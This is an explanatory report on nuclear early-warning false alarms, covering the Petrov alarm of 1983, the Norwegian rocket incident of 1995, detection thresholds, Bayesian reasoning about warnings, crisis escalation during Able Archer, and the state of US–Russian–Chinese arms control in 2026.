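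If the General Staff had believed the alarm, the next step, with the political leadership's authorization, would have been a "preliminary command." The Soviet command system physically could not carry a launch order in peacetime. The preliminary command switched on the channels that could, but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders could order a launch. A reserve command post could also have given the order if it lost contact with the leaders, but it too had to confirm explosions first, and a cloud reflection could not have caused any.

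On this reading, the Soviet Union did not practice launch on warning in 1983. Podvig traces the choice to a government commission of the late 1960s, which considered launch on warning but preferred to absorb an attack and retaliate with the missiles that survived. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so waiting seemed acceptable. Geography also made launch on warning less practical, because the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders and its satellites added little to the time for a decision. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, adds that Soviet officers expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days before any nuclear war, in which they could raise the readiness of their forces. In the early 1980s they did begin preparing to fire missiles while an attack was still arriving. Podvig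 calls this "launch from under attack," but unlike what American officials call launch under attack, it still waited for the first explosions.

Others read Soviet intentions differently. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer whose timeline of an American decision appears earlier, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Most Western observers at the time also assumed that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, because it had put so many warheads on land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy.

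Podvig has the better evidence because he can describe the sequence of commands, drawing on a book by Valery Yarynich, a specialist on Soviet command and control, and an interview with another specialist, Gennady Khromov. But his case has two weaknesses. He grants that the system technically allowed a true launch on warning, so the restraint came from doctrine and procedure, which leaders can set aside. His statement that there is no evidence the General Staff considered acting on the alarm also carries limited weight in a field with almost no documents. On his website, he is more careful about the effect of Petrov's own choice, writing, "We simply don't know what would have happened" if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack.

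### January 1995: a rocket from Norway

At about 06:24 Greenwich time on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII sounding rocket from the Andøya range in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Sounding rockets carry instruments up through the high atmosphere and fall back without entering orbit. This one flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,450 kilometers, far higher than the space station orbits. That brought it into view of the Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. The radar detected it, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

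Norway had announced the launch in advance, in a notice that listed the areas where parts of the rocket would fall so that ships could avoid them. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning army's command center either. In other accounts, the Russian Foreign Ministry did not pass it on because officials thought it concerned only mariners, to whom it was addressed. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from Andøya before, so the crew's experience of earlier launches there would not have helped much.

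In the alarming version of what followed, the radar crew thought they were watching a Trident, the nuclear missile carried by American submarines. In *a close call*, the American documentary series Frontline describes an object that broke into several sections, as a Trident releasing its warheads would, and seemed to be heading toward Moscow. A Trident from those waters could reach the Russian mainland in ten minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* explains that an attacker might fire just one missile because a single warhead exploded high in the atmosphere could blind Russia's radars and hide a much larger attack.

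The alarm then supposedly reached President Boris Yeltsin and his Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase" that links Russia's leaders to the command system. According to a history page by US European Command (EUCOM), Russian nuclear forces went on alert and Yeltsin had to decide whether to launch a nuclear barrage. A former CIA official called the event "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age." Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes that claim in order to question it.

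In all versions, the Russians kept tracking the rocket as it headed out to sea and stood down when they recognized it as harmless. It fell near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch. In one common account, the Russians took about eight minutes to work out that it was not coming toward Russia.

### Did Yeltsin open the briefcase?

Most of the dramatic details of the 1995 incident depend on Yeltsin's own statement. According to the Nuclear Museum in the United States, he told reporters the day after the launch that he had used his "little black case" for the first time and had contacted the Defense Ministry and his commanders while they followed the missile's path. Kimball and many others repeat this, some as Yeltsin's claim and some as fact.

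Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day. No disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the following day. Podvig cites a 2014 message from Blair for that evidence, and Blair was generally among those most worried about accidental war. Podvig also draws on an oral history workshop in London. According to Pelopidas in *The closest we came to nuclear war*, the workshop brought together Norwegian, American and Russian participants in the event for the first time.

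Early press reports were also unreliable. On the day of the launch, the Russian news agency Interfax, citing the Defense Ministry, reported that missile defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

Podvig has lowered his estimate of how far the alarm went. In 2005, he wrote in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that it seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket. Twenty years later, he said only that information about the launch appears to have reached some command center in Moscow. The Russian government has never officially disclosed the details. The American government may have known more. R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert."

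The Trident story has a weak point too. General Anatoly Sokolov of the missile-warning forces recalled that the duty officer reported "a ballistic missile which started from the Norwegian territory," according to the EurAsian Times' *5 Minutes" To Nuclear Attack!*. If the crew placed the launch on Norwegian soil, a submarine's missile was a poor explanation for it, and Norway has no ballistic missiles of its own. One man's recollection in a minor outlet is weak evidence, but it matches where the rocket came from. The course toward Moscow that Frontline reports was at best a first impression, since the rocket flew north.

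Russia's satellites may also have eased the alarm in 1995. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, holds that reliable satellites reassured Russian leaders that no attack was under way. Podvig's chart of satellite coverage shows that the system was working well that morning, with several satellites able to see the American missile fields. Most of them could not see launches at sea, so they could not have identified the rocket, but they could show that the large attack it was thought to conceal had not begun. It is not known whether anyone in Moscow relied on them that morning.

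Even if Yeltsin did open the case, the same two-step procedure applied as in 1983. At that stage, he and his commanders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did. The Russian military concluded that the system had worked exactly as it should and had stopped the alarm at the right time. That is a fair description of the outcome, but it leaves out that a routine notice about a scientific rocket had failed to reach the people watching for missiles.

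### A misread cloud and a misread rocket

In 1983 there were no missiles in the air over Montana, probably only cloud. Dual phenomenology, which checks a warning against a second kind of sensor, is meant to catch this kind of error, though the satellite data alone gave Petrov some reason for doubt within minutes.

In 1995, by contrast, the Olenegorsk radar correctly detected a large rocket, so a second sensor would only have confirmed the detection. As with the Soviet submarine launches of March 1980, continued tracking settled whether the rocket was a threat by showing where it was going. A copy of the Norwegian notice, which gave the launch site and the areas where the rocket would fall, could have settled this much sooner.

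Petrov's best argument would not have worked in 1995 either. He doubted the 1983 alarm because it showed only five missiles, when the expected attack was a massive launch from American soil. The attack that supposedly worried the Russians in 1995 would have begun with a single missile to blind their radars, so a lone rocket was what they would have expected to see. An officer who dismissed the alarm because there was only one rocket would have been right that day, but would also have dismissed a real attack of this kind.

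The two false alarms had different causes and led to different repairs. After 1983 Soviet engineers changed the satellites' hardware and software to filter out rare reflections, and the satellite over the Atlantic gave operators a second line of sight. The problem in 1995 was how launches were announced, and no change to the radar would have helped. Norway changed the way it announces them, and later agreements between governments also tried to address the problem.

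## Why do accurate warning systems still give false alarms?

NORAD could replace a bad chip, and Soviet engineers could filter out a rare reflection, but no repair can eliminate false alarms. A sensor sensitive enough to detect every missile will also react to some things that only resemble missiles. Commanders can adjust the rate of false alarms, but Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, which Hayes analyzes, treats the possibility as permanent.

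### Setting the threshold

A satellite that detects missile launches by measuring the brightness of hot spots can mistake sunlit clouds for missiles. Missile plumes are usually brighter, but the faintest plumes are dimmer than the brightest clouds. Engineers have to choose a brightness above which the system reports a launch. With a low threshold, the system detects almost every missile but also reports many clouds as launches. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but causes the system to miss some missiles. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater called the search for a balance "a continuing problem."

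In the master's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) also wrote that nobody can make missed attacks less likely without making false alarms more likely, or the reverse. That is true of a given sensor with a given amount of data, but a better sensor, or a second one that relies on a different physical effect, can reduce both errors at once.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm, which is why SAC did it so readily in June 1980. Firing a missile is irreversible, so it requires far stronger evidence.

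Procedures also set thresholds. Under the 2011 instruction, operators who warn troops abroad of shorter-range missiles must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may cut this to one, which speeds up reports but makes accidental ones more likely. If an operator fails to report a launch, the instruction counts it as a "mission failure", while a false report must be canceled immediately.

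### The radar filters of February 2023

The public saw this trade-off in 2023 in the radars that watch North American airspace for bombers and cruise missiles. These are not missile-warning radars, and nobody mistook what they found for a nuclear attack, but their operators face the same choice about where to set the threshold.

On 27 January 2023, the US command for the Indo-Pacific alerted NORAD to a Chinese surveillance balloon north of the Aleutian Islands. The balloon drifted over Alaska, western Canada and the continental United States until a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD had never before shot down an object in defense of the continent, according to *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025). NORAD then shot down three more objects, over Alaska on 10 February, the Yukon on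 11 February and Lake Huron on 12 February.

NORAD had changed its radar settings in between, as its commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained at a briefing on 12 February (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). Radars receive echoes from far more than aircraft, so operators use "velocity gates" to discard anything moving too slowly to be of interest. A balloon moves at the speed of the wind. NORAD adjusted the gates to show smaller and slower objects.

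VanHerck's deputy, Lieutenant General Alain Pelletier, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a lower filter risks more false contacts, possibly including birds and dust in the wind (testimony on openparliament.ca). Pelletier thought the change had probably made the three later detections possible. VanHerck said people were also looking harder. Sensitivity and attention rose together, so it's unclear from this episode how much each contributed.

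VanHerck assessed that none of the three objects posed a military threat. Officials could not say what they were, and Melissa Dalton, the assistant defense secretary at the briefing, said the president had acted out of caution. The objects also flew low enough to endanger airliners. Dalton acknowledged that earlier objects might have been overlooked, which is more likely when the detection threshold is high.

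Contacts can be hard to sort even with fighters on the spot. On the evening of 11 February, F-15s searched for an object over Montana that NORAD had detected on radar. The pilots found nothing before dark, the radar operators lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later a contact appeared farther east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object, so the "anomaly" had probably been real, though harmless. Fighters shot the object down over Lake Huron the next day.

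### The American record

The best public record of American missile warnings covers seven years. Marsh obtained these figures from NORAD:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
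| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The figures for 1979 match those of Hart and Goldwater, who also counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats in the first half of 1980. Their count of four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 also matches. They found no missile attack conferences in those years or earlier.

Over the seven years, officers held 999 display conferences on possible threats and took six of those threats to a threat assessment conference. The yearly number of display conferences rose almost sixfold, and Marsh gave three reasons for the rise other than a decline in the system. More sensitive sensors had come into service and needed calibration, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a display conference.

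The zeros after 1980 are also hard to interpret. Marsh credited greater care throughout the system, but also described a change in procedure that alone would have lowered the count. If a sensor site did not confirm a warning, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault at headquarters before calling a threat assessment conference. Under that procedure, the alarm of 3 June 1980 might never have appeared in the last column.

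Even the small numbers in that column are uncertain. Odom told Brzezinski that the conference of 21 June 1978 was the third that year, but NORAD counted only two for the whole year. Either NORAD left one out or Odom counted more loosely.

The published series stops in the mid-1980s. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear*, still had to use the 1977–83 figures to model the risk of war by mistake, and in 2026 Hayes found no current equivalent. But the number of real launches to sort through has grown. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at the satellite station in Colorado, and hundreds a day during recent wars in the Middle East and Ukraine.

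### Bayes' rule

How far should an officer believe a warning? The answer depends on how reliably the system detects an attack, how often it gives a warning when there is none, and how often attacks happen at all, which is the base rate. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the three. In words, the probability that a warning is real equals the rate of true warnings divided by the rate of all warnings, true and false. In symbols, with A for an attack and W for a warning:

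P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is the base rate, P(W | A) is the probability of a warning if there is an attack, and P(W | not A) is the probability of a warning if there is none.

Nobody knows the base rate of nuclear attack. If, for illustration, the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the system detects 99% of attacks, true warnings arrive at a rate of 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099 a year. In 1979 there were 78 conferences on possible threats, none of which was an attack. Some involved real foreign launches, but anything other than an attack counts as false here. At that rate of false warnings, the probability that any one warning is real is 0.00099 ÷ 78.00099, or about 1 in 79,000.

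This system is very accurate by ordinary standards. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if each of the 78 events lasted one minute, the system was correct in about 99.985% of the minutes without an attack. But attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false warnings than true ones. Better detection barely helps, because a sensor that never missed an attack would only raise the chance that a warning is real from 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 78,000.

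Events that reach a threat assessment conference are more credible because officers have already discarded the weaker ones. Four conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year, and under the same assumptions about 1 in 2,700 would be real. NORAD's average over the seven years was lower, about 0.86 a year, which gives roughly 1 in 870. The assumed base rate matters just as much. If the yearly chance of attack were 1 in 100, the 1 in 2,700 figure would become 1 in 270. A better classifier could reduce the number of false events but would not change the base rate.

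### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, reduces the risk from false alarms far more than any adjustment to a threshold. Marsh estimated how often false alarms from satellites and radars would coincide, assuming that they occur at random, independently of each other, and at a combined rate of one a year, which is close to the average for threat assessment conferences. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive and firing back takes at least three, so the second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first to support a mistaken launch in response to such missiles. The chance of that is 27 ÷ 525,600 (the number of minutes in a year), or about 0.00005, so such a coincidence would happen about once in 19,500 years.

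At that rate, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of attack and 99% detection by each sensor, Bayes' rule implies that a warning confirmed by both would be real about 19 times out of 20. The officer would no longer be right to doubt the warning, as with a single sensor.

These figures assume that the two kinds of sensor give false alarms independently. If one false alarm in a hundred misled both, false double warnings would come about once a century, and only about 1 double warning in 11 would be real. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several supposedly independent checks a common-cause failure. The test data of November 1979 could have caused one without the direct sensor feeds, because NORAD's screens showed the output of one computer system, whichever sensor the data supposedly came from.

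Marsh's figure also leaves out misread launches like that of March 1980, which a second sensor would only have confirmed.

### Why officers doubt, and what doubt may cost

In peacetime, an officer who disbelieves a warning is nearly always right. During the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979, Odom heard NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" over the telephone. The duty officer still held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom added that a few weeks earlier PARCS, the radar behind the false alarm of June 1978, had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit.

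High confidence in the system meant only that the radar was working, which it probably was, and not that an attack was likely. A tired officer with little time left could easily confuse the two and so ignore the base rate.

An officer who had declared all 999 possible threats of 1977–83 harmless without looking at the data would have been right every time. A careful officer who checked each one would have had the same record, so their records could not show which of them would recognize a real attack. NORAD also followed foreign test launches through the warning process, even when intelligence had reported the test in advance. These launches help to check whether satellites and radars can detect a missile, but they can't show whether a crew that has seen only false alarms would believe a true one.

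This is the danger Brown raised with Carter in the Department of Defense memo of June 1980. There is little evidence on whether it came true. SAC's crews ran to their aircraft on 6 June just as they had on 3 June, so one false alarm had not made them ignore the next. But SAC's orders at the time left its duty officer little choice, so the crews' reaction is weak evidence of what anyone believed. The rule Marsh described, under which NORAD's commander would look for a fault if the sensor site did not confirm a warning, builds doubt into the procedure. It is sensible as long as the site is working and can be reached.

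Officers have always weighed sensor data alongside strategic intelligence about the other side's intentions. Barrett and colleagues compare this intelligence to the prior probability in Bayes' rule, which here is the officers' estimate of the chance of an attack before any sensor data arrives. In a quiet year that estimate is tiny, so officers are right to doubt a warning. A crisis raises the estimate, which makes the same radar track much harder to dismiss.

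## How does distrust between states make a false alarm more dangerous?

When two states distrust each other, their officers already think an attack is more likely, may ask for less confirmation, and are quicker to mistake the other side's precautions for preparations to strike. The best evidence comes from 1979 to 1983, although historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was.

### The same alarm in a crisis

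In a quiet year, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack, about 1 in 2,700 of the alarms that reached a threat assessment conference would be real. Now suppose that a crisis lasts one month and carries a 10% chance of attack. Both figures are only illustrations. With 99% detection, true warnings arrive at a rate of 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.099, over the month. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, none of which concerned an attack, came at a rate of about 0.222 a month. Bayes' rule then gives:

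0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.222) ≈ 0.31

Such an alarm would be real about 31% of the time. At NORAD's lower average false-alarm rate for 1977–83, the figure would be 58%, because an alarm is more likely to be real when false alarms are rarer. A crisis would probably bring more false alarms, since both sides move forces and watch each other more closely. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the 31% would fall to 18%, which is still hundreds of times higher than in a quiet year.

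In the crisis month, a warning from both satellites and radars would be nearly conclusive. Suppose false alarms come at Marsh's rate of one a year, and one in a hundred misleads both kinds of sensor. About 99 in 100 double warnings would then be real in the crisis month, compared with 1 in 11 in a quiet year. An officer who could reasonably suspect a common-cause failure in the quiet year would have almost no grounds to suspect one in the crisis.

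This depends on the 10%, which officers would have to estimate from intelligence reports, speeches and troop movements. If they are wrong and the real chance of an attack is still 1 in 1,000 a year, they will think an alarm has a 31% chance of being real when the chance is 1 in 2,700. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's paper for the American research organization RAND, warns of one-sided crises, in which only one state believes there is a crisis. The calm state doesn't know that the other is frightened, so it has no reason to avoid frightening it further.

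### When one sensor is enough

According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already points to danger, so a false alarm from a single satellite or radar could supply the second indication. High confidence would then rest on one physical effect instead of the two that dual phenomenology normally requires.

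In a nuclear crisis, NORAD also treated an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack, because it worried that saboteurs might be responsible. Barrett's RAND paper gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong in Russia. A Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields, perhaps from oil fires or sunlight on clouds. Then orbital debris hits the satellite and it stops transmitting. Under rules like NORAD's, the operators would have two indications of attack, both with innocent causes.

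Russian procedures seem to change in a crisis too. According to a book edited by Podvig, a high alert would probably move the Russian command system into combat mode, in which the satellite signal may matter less. Officers could also send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though possibly after longer tracking and under stricter criteria. In peacetime, the Soviet system of 1983 could not carry a launch order until someone issued a preliminary command. A high alert might have removed that obstacle before any alarm began.

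These rules make some sense, because an attacker might well blind the sensors first, and a higher chance of attack does justify acting on less evidence. But they leave the system vulnerable for the whole crisis, which can last for weeks. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days, and Soviet forces for nearly as long. At the 1979–80 rate, a 30-day crisis has about a 1 in 5 chance of producing at least one alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference. Officers could still identify some of those as false by checking the sensor feeds, as they did with the faulty chip, but the risk is far higher than when two kinds of sensor must err at once.

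Time pressure also makes low-level alarms matter more. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers need one to six minutes to resolve such an alarm, while American leaders facing a submarine attack might have between zero and about five and a half minutes to decide. Their model therefore treats a low-level alarm during a crisis as serious if officers cannot resolve it in time.

Blair's 1993 account describes the Cold War. Current rules are secret, so the account is stronger evidence of how planners thought then than of what NORAD would do now.

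### Precautions the other side can see

In June 1980, Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines as a precaution. A Soviet officer who learned of this and knew that no Soviet missile was in flight might have wondered what the Americans were preparing. If Soviet forces had then raised their own alert, American intelligence would have reported it to officers still looking for confirmation of the original alarm. A false alarm can thus provoke a response that seems to confirm it.

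Journalists asked the Pentagon about such a "chain reaction" after the 1980 alarms. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier if the alarm had coincided with serious political tension or a Soviet missile test, and might have launched the bombers "or worse."

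No missile-warning false alarm is known to have set off the whole loop. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 were short, and it's unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American precautions at the time. Soviet leaders did learn of the November 1979 alarm from the American press, which reported it two days later.

On 14 November, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that "there should be no errors in such matters." He was particularly worried about press reports that top American leaders had not known of the warning at the time. American officials could take this as a sign that officers had dismissed the alarm quickly, but to Moscow it could look as if nuclear forces were moving without anyone in charge.

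The Pentagon drafted a reply that called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the wording gratuitously insulting. He also wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and found the complacency about them disturbing. The State Department feared that Moscow would use the incident to turn European allies against new American missiles, so it briefed NATO governments before answering. An official of modest rank finally delivered the reply on 4 December. The Soviet embassy answered that Brezhnev's message had come from "profound and natural concern" and that Moscow had not wanted a polemic.

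Both sides had reasons for suspicion, and the Soviet Union was about to invade Afghanistan. Still, within three weeks a message about a computer fault had turned into a quarrel over tone. The exchange gave Moscow little information that would have helped it interpret the next American alert.

### The Soviet search for a surprise attack

In March 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers that their objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy." The resulting intelligence program, RYaN (from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack"), was meant to detect a decision to attack before any missile was launched. In terms of Bayes' rule, RYaN supplied the prior probability of an attack that officers would use to interpret a sensor warning.

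A KGB directive of February 1983, which the National Security Archive republished in 2018, gave stations abroad 20 tasks, including finding out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Watching missile depots might have exposed real preparations for war, but most of the other signs have many peaceful causes, so a collection of them could look alarming without meaning much. The directive also warned that the West would probably prepare a nuclear attack under the guise of maneuvers or training. An agent who believed this would not be reassured to learn that a suspicious activity was only an exercise.

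According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the KGB apparently used a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. By 1984 the model rated Soviet power at only 45% of American power.

American forces gave Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, further reasons to worry. US warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. A history by the US National Security Agency concluded that these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." In April 1983, during an exercise with about 40 ships, Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. The State Department rejected the Soviet protest, saying the United States did not recognize the island as Soviet. Andropov then ordered his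 forces to shoot at any further aircraft that crossed into Soviet territory.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Andropov's order probably made such a mistake more likely, though it doesn't by itself explain why the pilot fired on an airliner. Petrov's false alarm came 25 days later. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Andropov believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with 30 for a missile from America.

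### Able Archer

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to a British intelligence summary, that year's changes included substantially different procedures and message formats, and a script that moved forces on paper from normal readiness through each level of alert. Jones and colleagues report that some aircraft also taxied out with realistic dummy warheads. A related exercise had flown 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence.

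The Soviet Union and its allies responded on a scale that American intelligence had not seen before. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other military flights from 4 to 10 November and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. Some air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity. When his commander asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces, Perroots advised against it because the evidence was insufficient. The exercise ended without incident. In a 1989 memo, shortly before he retired, Perroots asked what might have happened if the United States had responded with a precautionary alert. The CIA acknowledged in its reply, published by the National Security Archive, that another officer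 in his position might have recommended one, with "serious escalatory consequences."

That memo prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House. Its 1990 report concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger." The board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought some of their forces were preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike. It judged that Perroots had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told officers that Soviet thinking had changed.

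### Did Moscow expect an attack?

American intelligence had concluded otherwise in 1984. The official estimate held that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict," noting that only selected air units had raised their readiness, whereas a state expecting a nuclear attack would have alerted far more of its forces. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* reports that the analysts who wrote the estimate later stood by their findings. The 1990 board had access to all the American files and drew on more than 75 interviews, but it had no original Soviet documents and interviewed no Soviet officials.

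Most of the Eastern evidence in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) supports the 1984 estimate. East German planners knew the script of Able Archer beforehand and reported that its rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack. One recalled that the Soviet military listened to NATO's nuclear release channels every hour and believed it would recognize a real order. A month before the exercise, a senior KGB official said the central decisions about RYaN's computer work had not yet been made. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief called the program a "burdensome waste of time."

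Both sides of the debate can quote General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces, who said that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert during Able Archer, and also that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. These statements are compatible because an officer can think an attack unlikely and still prepare for it, as Strategic Air Command did when it started its engines on data it knew to be ambiguous.

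Other evidence fits this middle position. In February 1984, an article in a confidential Soviet General Staff journal described it as "difficult to catch the difference" between NATO's 1983 exercises and preparations for large-scale aggression. Because the article was written for officers, it is better evidence of real concern than the defense minister's similar warning in *Pravda*, which was partly propaganda. Even so, the National Security Archive, which has long argued that the danger was real, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. In a report the Archive obtained, the CIA admitted it did not know how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had manufactured for their own ends.

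A false alarm can become dangerous even when leaders do not believe an attack is about to begin, as Soviet leaders probably did not in November 1983. If commanders think an exercise might hide an attack, they are more likely to believe a sensor warning. None of the accounts of NATO's Able Archer exercise that month mentions a missile-warning false alarm during it, so nobody knows how Soviet commanders would have treated one. Listening to the channels NATO used for nuclear release orders would have helped them dismiss it, unless the new message formats had made a real order harder to recognize.

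### Does fear make leaders more careful?

The dread of nuclear war may also hold leaders back, and a simple calculation shows how strong this restraint could be. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the harm of waiting if it is real, and C the harm of firing if it is false. Firing makes sense only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

In a quiet year, with p at 1 in 2,700, L would have to be about 2,700 times as large as C to justify firing. In the crisis month, with p at 31%, it would have to be only about 2.2 times as large. But by waiting, a state mainly risks losing some of its missiles and perhaps its command posts, while firing on a false alarm starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. A leader who is sure that enough weapons would survive an attack should wait even at 31%.

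Officers and leaders have sometimes shown restraint despite distrust. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis did not cause a launch. Petrov doubted the satellite warning in a very tense month, and Perroots chose not to respond to the Soviet alert. A week after Able Archer, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. Andropov told Vice President George H. W. Bush that the two sides had to behave as "sober-minded and normal people" when it came to specific matters.

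The restraint fails at higher probabilities. With a double warning in a crisis, p is about 99%, and firing makes sense if L is as little as a hundredth of C. The restraint is also weaker for a leader who expects the first strike to destroy the government and most of the weapons, because L is then very large.

Fear of nuclear war can also push a state toward firing. The KGB directive on RYaN called for early notice so that the Soviet Union would have time for "retaliatory measures", which the National Security Archive interprets as a preemptive strike. The CIA report on Soviet doctrine found a strong bias for preemption. It also said that the Soviet Union practiced launch on warning, but Podvig's account of 1983 disputes this. Much of the danger arises before any leader decides. Duty officers apply the crisis rules and send crews to their aircraft, and the leader then judges a situation that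 these steps have already made worse.

We can't tell from the historical record how leaders would behave. Barrett and colleagues found no case on which to base the probability that a leader would launch on a mistaken high-level warning during a US–Russian crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

### How much trust is left in 2026?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Russia offered to keep to the limits informally, but the United States did not respond before the treaty expired (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026).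 The United States wants a new agreement that includes China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020.

Some channels of communication between the United States and Russia remain. In March 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the agreement under which the two countries notify each other of ballistic missile launches still worked, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). The agreement helps prevent a test launch from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't protect against false alarms caused by a faulty chip or sunlight reflecting off clouds. On the day New START expired, the two countries also agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had been suspended since 2021, which could give officers someone to ask about an ambiguous alert.

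Wider cooperation is harder. In August, Russia's foreign ministry rejected a call by the United States and 40 other countries for at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that in October Ryabkov said he saw no preconditions for resuming arms control talks with Washington.

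The United States and China held their last meeting devoted to nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026, officials from the two countries met quietly over American accusations that China had resumed nuclear testing. The same article covers the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, where Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps. Xi called for open communication channels and ways to manage crises, and warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* (2026).

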